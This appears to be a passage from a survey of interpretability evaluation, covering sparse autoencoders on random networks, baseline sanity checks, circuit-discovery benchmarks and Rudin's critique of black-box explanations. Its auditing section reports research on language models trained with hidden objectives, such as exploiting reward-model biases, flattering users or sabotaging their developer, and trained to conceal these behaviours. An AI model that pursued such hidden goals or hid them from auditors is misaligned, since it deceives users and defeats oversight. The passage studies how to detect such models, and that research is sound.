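where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, in the texts that activate it most. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that is active only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, so later latents depended less on single tokens. In random models it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way.

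The noise control had high entropy in every layer, so entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction. A latent is more likely to represent something abstract if it activates on many different tokens and has a description that predicts when it activates.

### Why random networks have readable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that text is already sparse, since any passage uses only a few of the available words and concepts, and random layers preserve this structure. Suppose a layer receives

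x = Dz + noise

where z lists the strengths of many features, almost all of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The feature directions have changed, but the same few features are active. For example, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A matrix that turns (a, b) into (a + b, 2b) moves them to (1, 0), (0.37, 1.74) and (−1.37, −1.74). Inputs with one active feature still fall along three separate lines, and an SAE can learn these lines much as it would the original ones.

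The second hypothesis is that random networks add sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed dense random noise through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs were sparse. Word embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such a network. These toy experiments show that both effects can occur, but not which one matters more in a transformer.

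Some earlier results were different. Anthropic researchers ran this test on single-layer transformers in 2023, and according to Heap and colleagues, automated scores clearly separated the trained networks from the random ones. The random networks had many latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file". Others, which the researchers couldn't interpret, were active in seemingly arbitrary bits of code or LaTeX. The clear separation in scores fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models.

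Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare. The results may also differ because researchers can check a chess latent against the actual position of the pieces, which is a stricter test than asking whether a description predicts when the latent is active.

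Defenders of SAEs replied soon after the first version of the paper appeared. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter argued that random networks score well because they still have single-token latents, which are the easiest kind to describe. "Active on this word" is a complete description of such a latent, and a language model can apply it almost perfectly. The commenter added that all three random-network latents sampled in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Another blamed the evaluation method and was willing to bet that latents from random networks would look much worse on inspection.

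The entropy results support this reply, as does *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which analyzed 3.5 million latents in five trained models and found that single-token latents are concentrated in the first layer. Heap and colleagues themselves say that SAEs may capture much more from trained transformers than from random ones, and that average scores fail to show it.

Another worry in the same thread, that SAEs may learn features of the data rather than of the model, is harder to dismiss. An SAE learns only from activations, which carry much information about the text, and standard training doesn't check which of that information the later layers use.

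### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as trained and restricted the SAE. They trained three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay random, while the encoder, which decides when each latent is active, learns freely.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.
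- Frozen encoder: random weights fix what each latent responds to. The SAE learns only the directions and how strong a response must be to activate a latent.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. Besides reconstruction, Korznikov and colleagues measured three things:

- Interpretability: a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.
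- Sparse probing: the experimenters pick the one latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other texts. They then train a classifier on that latent alone. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- Causal editing: they copy latents from "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris, to make the model place Paris in Japan but still predict that people there speak French. The score averages success at the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

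On interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. The other results, for SAEs with about 160 latents active at a time, were:

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

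Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. But their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, the frozen decoder for probing (0.69) and the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability (0.87) and editing (0.73). No single baseline reached all three figures.

The baselines could also still learn a good deal. Interpretability and probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and both baselines behind those two figures left the encoder free to learn. The frozen-encoder baseline is a better check on these measures. It achieved about 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing on probing, but only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. This is well short of matching the trained SAE, but still a lot for detectors with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues plausibly suggest that among tens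 of thousands of latents, some will fit any given concept by chance.

Each latent in the soft-frozen decoder can turn a long way towards a useful feature, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to point exactly along a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. A latent can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every other direction.

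Requiring each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its random starting direction reduces the largest possible perpendicular component from 0.6 to about 0.31. Under this tighter limit, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. An SAE can therefore do well on these measures with directions that are mostly random.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the tests on a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, with two SAE designs and three training runs for each SAE. Fully trained SAEs significantly outperformed the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. On the two additional layers, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, little better than an edit that changes nothing, so a baseline could match them with almost no editing success.

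The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from observing an ordinary SAE during training. After 5% of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most directions had barely moved from their random starting points. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a related problem for SAEs trained with limited computing power. Their reconstruction can seem to have stopped improving while the directions from separate runs are hardly more alike than those of random dictionaries, as would be expected if each run stays close to its own starting point.

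### Features that the SAE should have found

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations with known features. They placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and activated about 20 of them in each example. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

The tests covered four SAE designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for every example, while BatchTopK keeps that number only on average over a batch. JumpReLU learns the threshold at which each latent becomes active, and Matryoshka arranges its latents in a hierarchy.

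When all the features were equally common, the TopK sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three sparse autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

In real models some features are much more common than others, so a second version of the test varied the frequencies. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. In this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features.

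This is evidence about the SAEs themselves as well as the scores. Unlike real features, the features in this test occurred independently of one another, but TopK also did best on another synthetic benchmark with correlated features. Its advantage may not carry over to language models. On Gemma 2 2B, frozen versions of TopK performed nearly as well as the fully trained version, as was true of the other designs.

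### Probes and the dead salmon

Probing classifiers had the same problem years earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, in badly designed experiments, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed comparing a probe's accuracy with that of the same kind of probe trained on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a fixed random label. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. If a probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, most of its success could be memorisation. A probe that gets 95% and 70% is better evidence about the representation, even though it is less accurate on parts of speech.

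*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general test for such artefacts. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

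The proposed test runs the whole interpretability method on B randomized networks as well as on the real one, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05. The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
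|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer is far better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Far better, even from the embeddings alone | The last layers are significantly better |

For the place names, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, so this comparison isolates what the later layers add. The embeddings alone gave an R-squared of about 0.45. With random layers, it fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the locations were easier to read from the trained layers.

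If a probe does about as well on a randomized model as on the trained one, its accuracy isn't evidence that training taught the layer to compute the property. The layer may still contain the information. For example, a token's part of speech can often be predicted from its identity, and that information can survive layers with random weights, much as an image's outline survives in some saliency maps.

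### Circuits and causal abstraction in random networks

A search can also find a working circuit in an untrained network. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a large image classifier with random weights contains a subnetwork that recognises ImageNet photographs about as well as a smaller trained network. Choosing which connections to keep was itself a kind of training. If a program selects a circuit for its performance on a task, some of that performance may come from the selection. *The Dead Salmons* also points out that Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive searches found many incompatible explanations even for random networks.

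In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on the circuit, and whether all the circuit's parts are necessary. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits that programmers had built into a model met these criteria well, while those that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

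Méloux and colleagues used causal abstraction to match candidate algorithms to their XOR networks by swapping intermediate values. This approach raises the problem more directly. The match depends on an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually restrict this map to linear functions.

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that without any such restriction on the map, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm. This is because the map can do the computation instead of the network. If a random network has different activations for every input, a sufficiently powerful map can identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables. After the researcher replaces a variable, the map only has to find some activation from which the network happens to give the right output. In one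 experiment, such maps achieved perfect scores on indirect object identification with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

Beating a random network is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. A circuit can do so and still be only one of many that fit equally well. The paper therefore proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Before looking for one, a researcher should specify three things:

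- the questions about the network that the explanation has to answer, and how much each one counts
- the kinds of explanation allowed, such as subgraphs or linear probes
- a measure D of the difference between two answers

The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The researcher looks for the explanation with the lowest error, and reports that error, its uncertainty, and any other explanations that do equally well.

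A small example shows why the choice of questions matters. Suppose A and B each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. If the only question is whether a circuit gives the right output after everything outside it is set to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfect, and preferring small circuits leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Asking what happens when someone sets A or B directly rules out both. With X at 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, but the circuit {B} ignores A and predicts 0. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when someone sets B to 1, so only {A, B} is left.

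The interventions to try are obvious in this case. In a large network, backup components may take over only in certain contexts, and finding interventions that distinguish the candidates is still an open problem. Under the proposal, researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they already prefer, but they must state their choice so that readers can see which alternatives they never considered.

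The framework helps explain what went wrong in the SAE tests. One of the paper's four kinds of failure is a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what they claim. The automated score measures how well a description predicts a latent's activity. Using it as evidence that the network learned an abstract feature is such a mismatch, and sampling more latents wouldn't fix it.

### Failures of scores and failures of methods

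Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, and this is the right reading of the tests on random transformers. A readable latent may correctly describe a random transformer, since Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a basic computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input. By contrast, a Guided Backpropagation map that stays the same when the last layers become random carries almost no information about those layers.

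Better scores would not fix every problem. On the artificial data, three of the four SAE designs missed nearly all the features they were supposed to find, and a better score would only have made this easier to notice. An unrestricted alignment map can't provide evidence that a model implements an algorithm, however carefully researchers measure the match. They have to change the method, for example by limiting the map to linear functions, and then justify that limit.

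Researchers usually test whether an SAE describes the model rather than the data by changing a latent and checking whether the output changes. But on causal editing, the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder did as well as the fully trained one, even though its directions stayed close to random. A successful edit therefore shows that a set of latents can control an output, but not that the model represents the fact along those directions.

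Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and comparing the results on each measure. The frozen encoder is the most important baseline for claims about what a latent detects, and the frozen decoder is the most important for claims about the direction in which the model stores something. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained SAE beat the frozen encoder by 0.08 on probing and the frozen decoder by 0.17 on editing.

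## Tests in which the right answer is known

An SAE that outscores its random baselines has learned something in training, but its latents may still describe the model wrongly. A saliency map that changes with the model's weights may also be wrong. To check whether an explanation is correct, researchers need a model whose workings they already partly know. They can plant a fault in an ordinary model, such as reliance on the hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, or build a model that runs an algorithm they chose. Then they apply the explanation method and see whether it finds the fault or the algorithm.

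A method can pass such a test and still not be worth using, because a developer who suspects the tag can cover it and rerun the model. The more practical tests therefore also compare the method with simpler alternatives, such as looking at the model's mistakes or trying many prompts.

### Four faults in image classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 attribution methods on four kinds of fault: misleading backgrounds, wrong training labels, layers reset to random weights, and test images unlike the training data.

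To create the first fault, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird in the training set against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier could sort pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds, and a correct map should highlight them. They compared the maps with two masks, one that marks the whole background evenly and one that weights the background by the same method's map of the scene without the animal. The maps' structural similarity (SSIM) to the second mask was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical, and they conclude that the methods can detect this fault.

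The second mask is an easier test, though, because it comes partly from the method being tested. VarGrad had the highest similarity to this mask, 0.98, but its similarity to the even mask was only 0.075. Most of the other methods had a similarity to the even mask between 0.44 and 0.70.

The maps did little to reveal wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same image from a model that had learned its correct label and one that had learned the wrong one. The similarity was at least 0.73 for every method, so a user probably couldn't identify a mislabelled image from its map. The results for the reset layers matched the earlier randomization tests. Maps of the unfamiliar images from the wrong network often looked much like those from the right one, even when their pixel rankings were quite different.

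In a user study, 54 people played quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on image backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. The testers firmly rejected models with the other faults, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

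### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

Confirming that a model relies on image backgrounds is easier than suspecting it in the first place. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues considered an engineer who does not suspect that a shortcut exists. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same signal to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10%.

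These are the average SSIM scores for plain gradient maps when the signal was a tag:

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, and a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it (first row), but the values are nearly as high when the model doesn't (second row), and for dogs they are higher. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

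The third row describes the engineer's situation, with no tagged images to look at. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. The two models' maps evidently differ, since the scores are low, but the engineer has no sound model for comparison, gradient maps are noisy, and an untagged image contains no tag for a map to highlight. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the four attribution methods in the study all did badly, even for someone who knew what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way of comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective.

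In a second study, only some of the 200 participants were told about the possible shortcuts. Among those not told, the median rating of a faulty model was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without one, so the explanations made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who were told, only users of TCAV, the concept-based method, rejected the model, giving it a median rating of 2.

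TCAV requires the user to name a concept and supply examples of it, so it can only check a suspicion the user already has. A user who suspects that a model relies on a tag could also paste the tag onto other images and see whether the predictions change. This is how Adebayo and colleagues established which models were faulty.

### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier. Four were small patches (such as a smiley face), four were visual styles, and four were everyday objects. One of the object triggers made the classifier tend to label pictures containing a fork as a cicada.

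Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods an easy version of the problem, in which the image already contained a patch and the map only had to show where. They measured the correlation between the map and the patch's true location across 100 images in each of two networks, and used an edge detector as the baseline. Only occlusion consistently beat the baseline. Plain gradients, LIME and sampled Shapley values were modestly better than it on average, but integrated gradients and LRP were not.

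The measure slightly disadvantages some methods. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes, a correct map would highlight only the eyes and score worse than one that covers the whole patch. Occlusion may benefit because it tends to produce solid blobs. Still, a user looking for an unknown trigger would want a map to do better than an edge detector.

Finding a trigger is harder without an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues tried nine methods that generate images from scratch to provoke a given answer. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to choose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% with any single method, and no method worked for triggers that were visual styles.

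Some of these methods use the network's internals. Feature visualization, which Olah helped develop, generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Images for the internal neurons most closely linked to the wrong answer helped people less than images for the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger by a pattern across many neurons, so looking at a few mostly adds distractions.

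### Transformers with known circuits

To test circuit discovery, researchers need a network whose circuit they have chosen themselves. A compiler called Tracr can turn a short program into the weights of a transformer, but most of those weights are zero, so the result looks nothing like a trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of them from Tracr programs and one a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training had three aims:

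- The network gives the right output.
- If a component stands for one of the program's variables, patching it from another input changes the output just as changing the variable would.
- Patching any other component has no effect.

They added the third aim to an existing technique. Without it, components outside the intended circuit can do some of the computation, so that the intended circuit is only part of the real one.

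Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on 16 of these networks. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If a method gives the true edges scores of 5 and 2 and the other edges scores of 3, 1 and 0, the true edge scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

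ACDC, which relies on real patching, generally did best. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it, though 16 networks are too few to establish that the two are equally good. Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because the gradients in these networks were very small. They may have been small because training continued until every patch had the intended effect, and plain EAP might not have this problem in an ordinary network.

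Even here, the right answer depends somewhat on the kind of ablation. Only the circuit's components affected the output under mean ablation, as intended, but some other components also affected it under zero ablation. The training had used activations from real inputs, so it did not ensure the same result when activations were set to zero.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared a wider range of methods on four tasks, in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. (MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.) Nobody knows the true circuits of those models, so the benchmark mostly measures how well a circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the whole network N:

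f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the logits of the right answer and of the answer to the corrupted prompt, and ∅ is the network with every component patched. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and average its distance from 1. They also trained one small network with a known IOI circuit. Some of the results for IOI were:

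| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

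EAP-IG with blended inputs did best overall across the tasks and models, even beating the true patching that it estimates. Mueller and colleagues had to run true patching on fewer examples because it is so slow. True patching also tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once.

On the known circuit, however, this version of EAP-IG did slightly worse than plain EAP, and true patching did worse than random scores. These results come from one small network, so they aren't enough to settle the ranking. Still, they mean that the evidence for the winning method is mostly that its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, which many different circuits can do. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark improved circuit discovery by combining several methods and by filtering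 out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Latents against neurons

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues suppose that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. If a set of neurons or latents holds the position, replacing their activations with those from another question should change the answer in a predictable way. The table gives the percentage of these swaps that had the predicted result, averaged over layers.

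| What gets swapped | Answer's position: Gemma 2 2B / Llama 3.1 8B | City's country: Gemma 2 2B / Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this variable | 77 / 77 | 57 / 58 |
| Selected neurons | 63 / 66 | 53 / 53 |
| Selected SAE latents | 51 / 58 | 49 / 50 |
| The whole list of activations | 44 / 46 | 49 / 47 |

The same program selected the neurons and the latents, using the same training examples. On this average, neurons beat latents in all 16 comparisons across the benchmark, although latents did slightly better in a few cases when each method could use its best layer. The specially trained directions usually did better than both. They had an advantage because they were trained using the hypothesis they were meant to confirm, but their results suggest that single neurons aren't the best units and that the SAEs had not produced better ones.

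The right answer in this track is a hypothesis about the model. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry the one. Every method performed at chance on Gemma 2 2B. The methods may have failed, or the model may not carry at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, seems to add by combining an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

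In the later competition, non-linear methods were substantially better at finding the variables. This result is hard to interpret because a sufficiently flexible map can compute a variable that the network never computed.

### SAEs on practical tasks

In May 2024, Casper complained in the forum post *EIS XIII* that Anthropic's SAE research had yet to show any practical advantage over baselines. Results from the following year mostly supported the complaint.

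In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with simpler methods. The SAE probes did not consistently outperform them, even under difficult conditions, where good features should help most. SAEs had also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, which saliency maps had trouble with, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers warn that how well an SAE reconstructs activations may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

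At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe trained directly on the activations detected it better and used much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority in 2025.

The results for steering are more mixed. To steer a model, a researcher changes its activations while it writes, for example by strengthening a latent, so that the text turns towards some concept. In *AxBench* (2025), simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this result. When labelled examples were used to choose and name the latents, SAEs came close to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of added weights. SAEs may therefore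 have done worse in AxBench because the wrong latents were chosen. But needing labelled examples removes one of the main attractions of an SAE, the chance of finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

These results have affected what researchers work on. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team moved from reverse engineering towards measurable tasks related to safety. Nanda's example is Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model realises that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

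### Auditing language models

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 auditing exercise in which four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The model exploited biases in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so.

One model is too few for general conclusions about auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore contains 56, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. Four models have each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of instilling it and two ways of training the model not to admit it.

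The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each condition had 16 audits per model.

| Investigator's tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Best tool without access to internals | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

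With the best tool, another AI model writes varied opening passages, and the investigator sees how the target model continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. Two similar tools came second and third.

Internal tools helped only with some models. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that Sheshadri and colleagues had taught the behaviour through documents describing it and given the weaker training against confessing. With models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference, and on the harder targets they often made results worse. SAEs helped little on any type of model. The activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, was one of the better internal tools and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

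A tool can produce a poor result even when it finds something useful. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that the investigator sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same SAE, but it might also write better prompts, so the gap between the tools could grow or shrink.

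### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault can be easier to find than a natural one. Casper and colleagues point out that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations. Their patches and styles changed the classifier's answer at least 82% of the time, while the everyday objects, which most resemble natural flaws, did so only 31% to 43% of the time. They tested the attribution methods only on the patches. In AuditBench, success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned from documents, and far less often when it had learned from conversations. In a 2026 auditing game, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company but did not train them to hide the sabotage, though a real saboteur presumably would hide it.

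Planting a known answer in a network can also make a test too hard. The tiny gradients in InterpBench's networks may have had this effect on plain edge attribution patching (EAP). *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that results from planted faults might not carry over to real debugging.

It would be better to judge both traditions by the natural faults they have uncovered, but Casper and colleagues say that interpretability tools of all kinds have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. LIME, a post-hoc method, exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on words like "Posting". Casper and colleagues also searched for ordinary photographs that fool a classifier when pasted into another picture, and found that a cat can make it mistake a photocopier for a printer. That search compares internal activations but doesn't explain the mechanism,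 so it belongs to neither tradition.

Circuit research has found mechanisms that nobody planted, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small and the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. These are real findings about how models work, but they didn't lead anyone to a fault that mattered in practice. The IOI circuit did allow a correct prediction that a second mention of Mary would cause errors, a modest example of what mechanistic researchers hope for.

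None of these experiments tests both traditions on the same task. AuditBench's 13 sets of tools include no input attributions, and Casper and colleagues tested no SAEs or circuits. In all the tests, though, simple methods were hard to beat, whether that meant editing an image, training a linear probe or trying many prompts.

Internal tools should have their biggest advantage when a model behaves well on every prompt an auditor can try. AuditBench doesn't test this case, because all of its models show their hidden behaviour in suitable conversations. Barez and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that it was unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to detect the failures that behavioural tests miss.

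## The case against explaining black boxes, applied to mechanistic interpretability

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and other institutions should ask for models that people can read, rather than explanations of complicated ones, whenever a decision can seriously harm someone. Rudin criticizes surrogates and saliency maps, but much of the argument also applies to mechanistic interpretability.

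### Rudin's premises and the replies

Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model meant to replicate most of the behaviour of a black box, which is a model that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or a trade secret. Such an explanation "must be wrong" somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, it would equal the black box and nobody would need both. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't be sure when to trust it.

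Even a surrogate that predicts the outputs well may give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear surrogate could give weight to race even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

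The claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for explanations that simplify what the model computes. The formula min(x1 + x2, 1) matches the OR network exactly on non-negative inputs and is easier to read than the weights. Rudin allows for this case but would say that the network was already interpretable.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) grants that most post-hoc explanations are approximations but argues that they can still produce knowledge, as simplified models do throughout science. Its example is a study of diabetes in which researchers trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. Attribution methods suggested that the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells mattered. The researchers then measured that distance and found it significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass.

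Rudin's objection doesn't affect this finding, because the evidence for the finding is the measured distance. But a defendant wants to know what the model did, and has no separate measurement to check the explanation against. Oh limits the defence to supervised models used in science, and concedes that there are no measurable criteria yet for whether an explanation is true within stated bounds.

Rudin's second premise is that explanations often leave out what matters. For one photograph of a dog, an image classifier's saliency map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Oh replies that a partial explanation can still suggest a hypothesis or expose a flaw. LIME, for example, exposed a flaw in the newsgroup classifier.

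The third premise is that choosing a readable model needn't reduce accuracy. Rudin gives a complete model, made of three rules, for predicting rearrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Readable results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance much more.

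Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that readable models exist. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the best possible accuracy, and these models make up the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, although finding it can be computationally hard.

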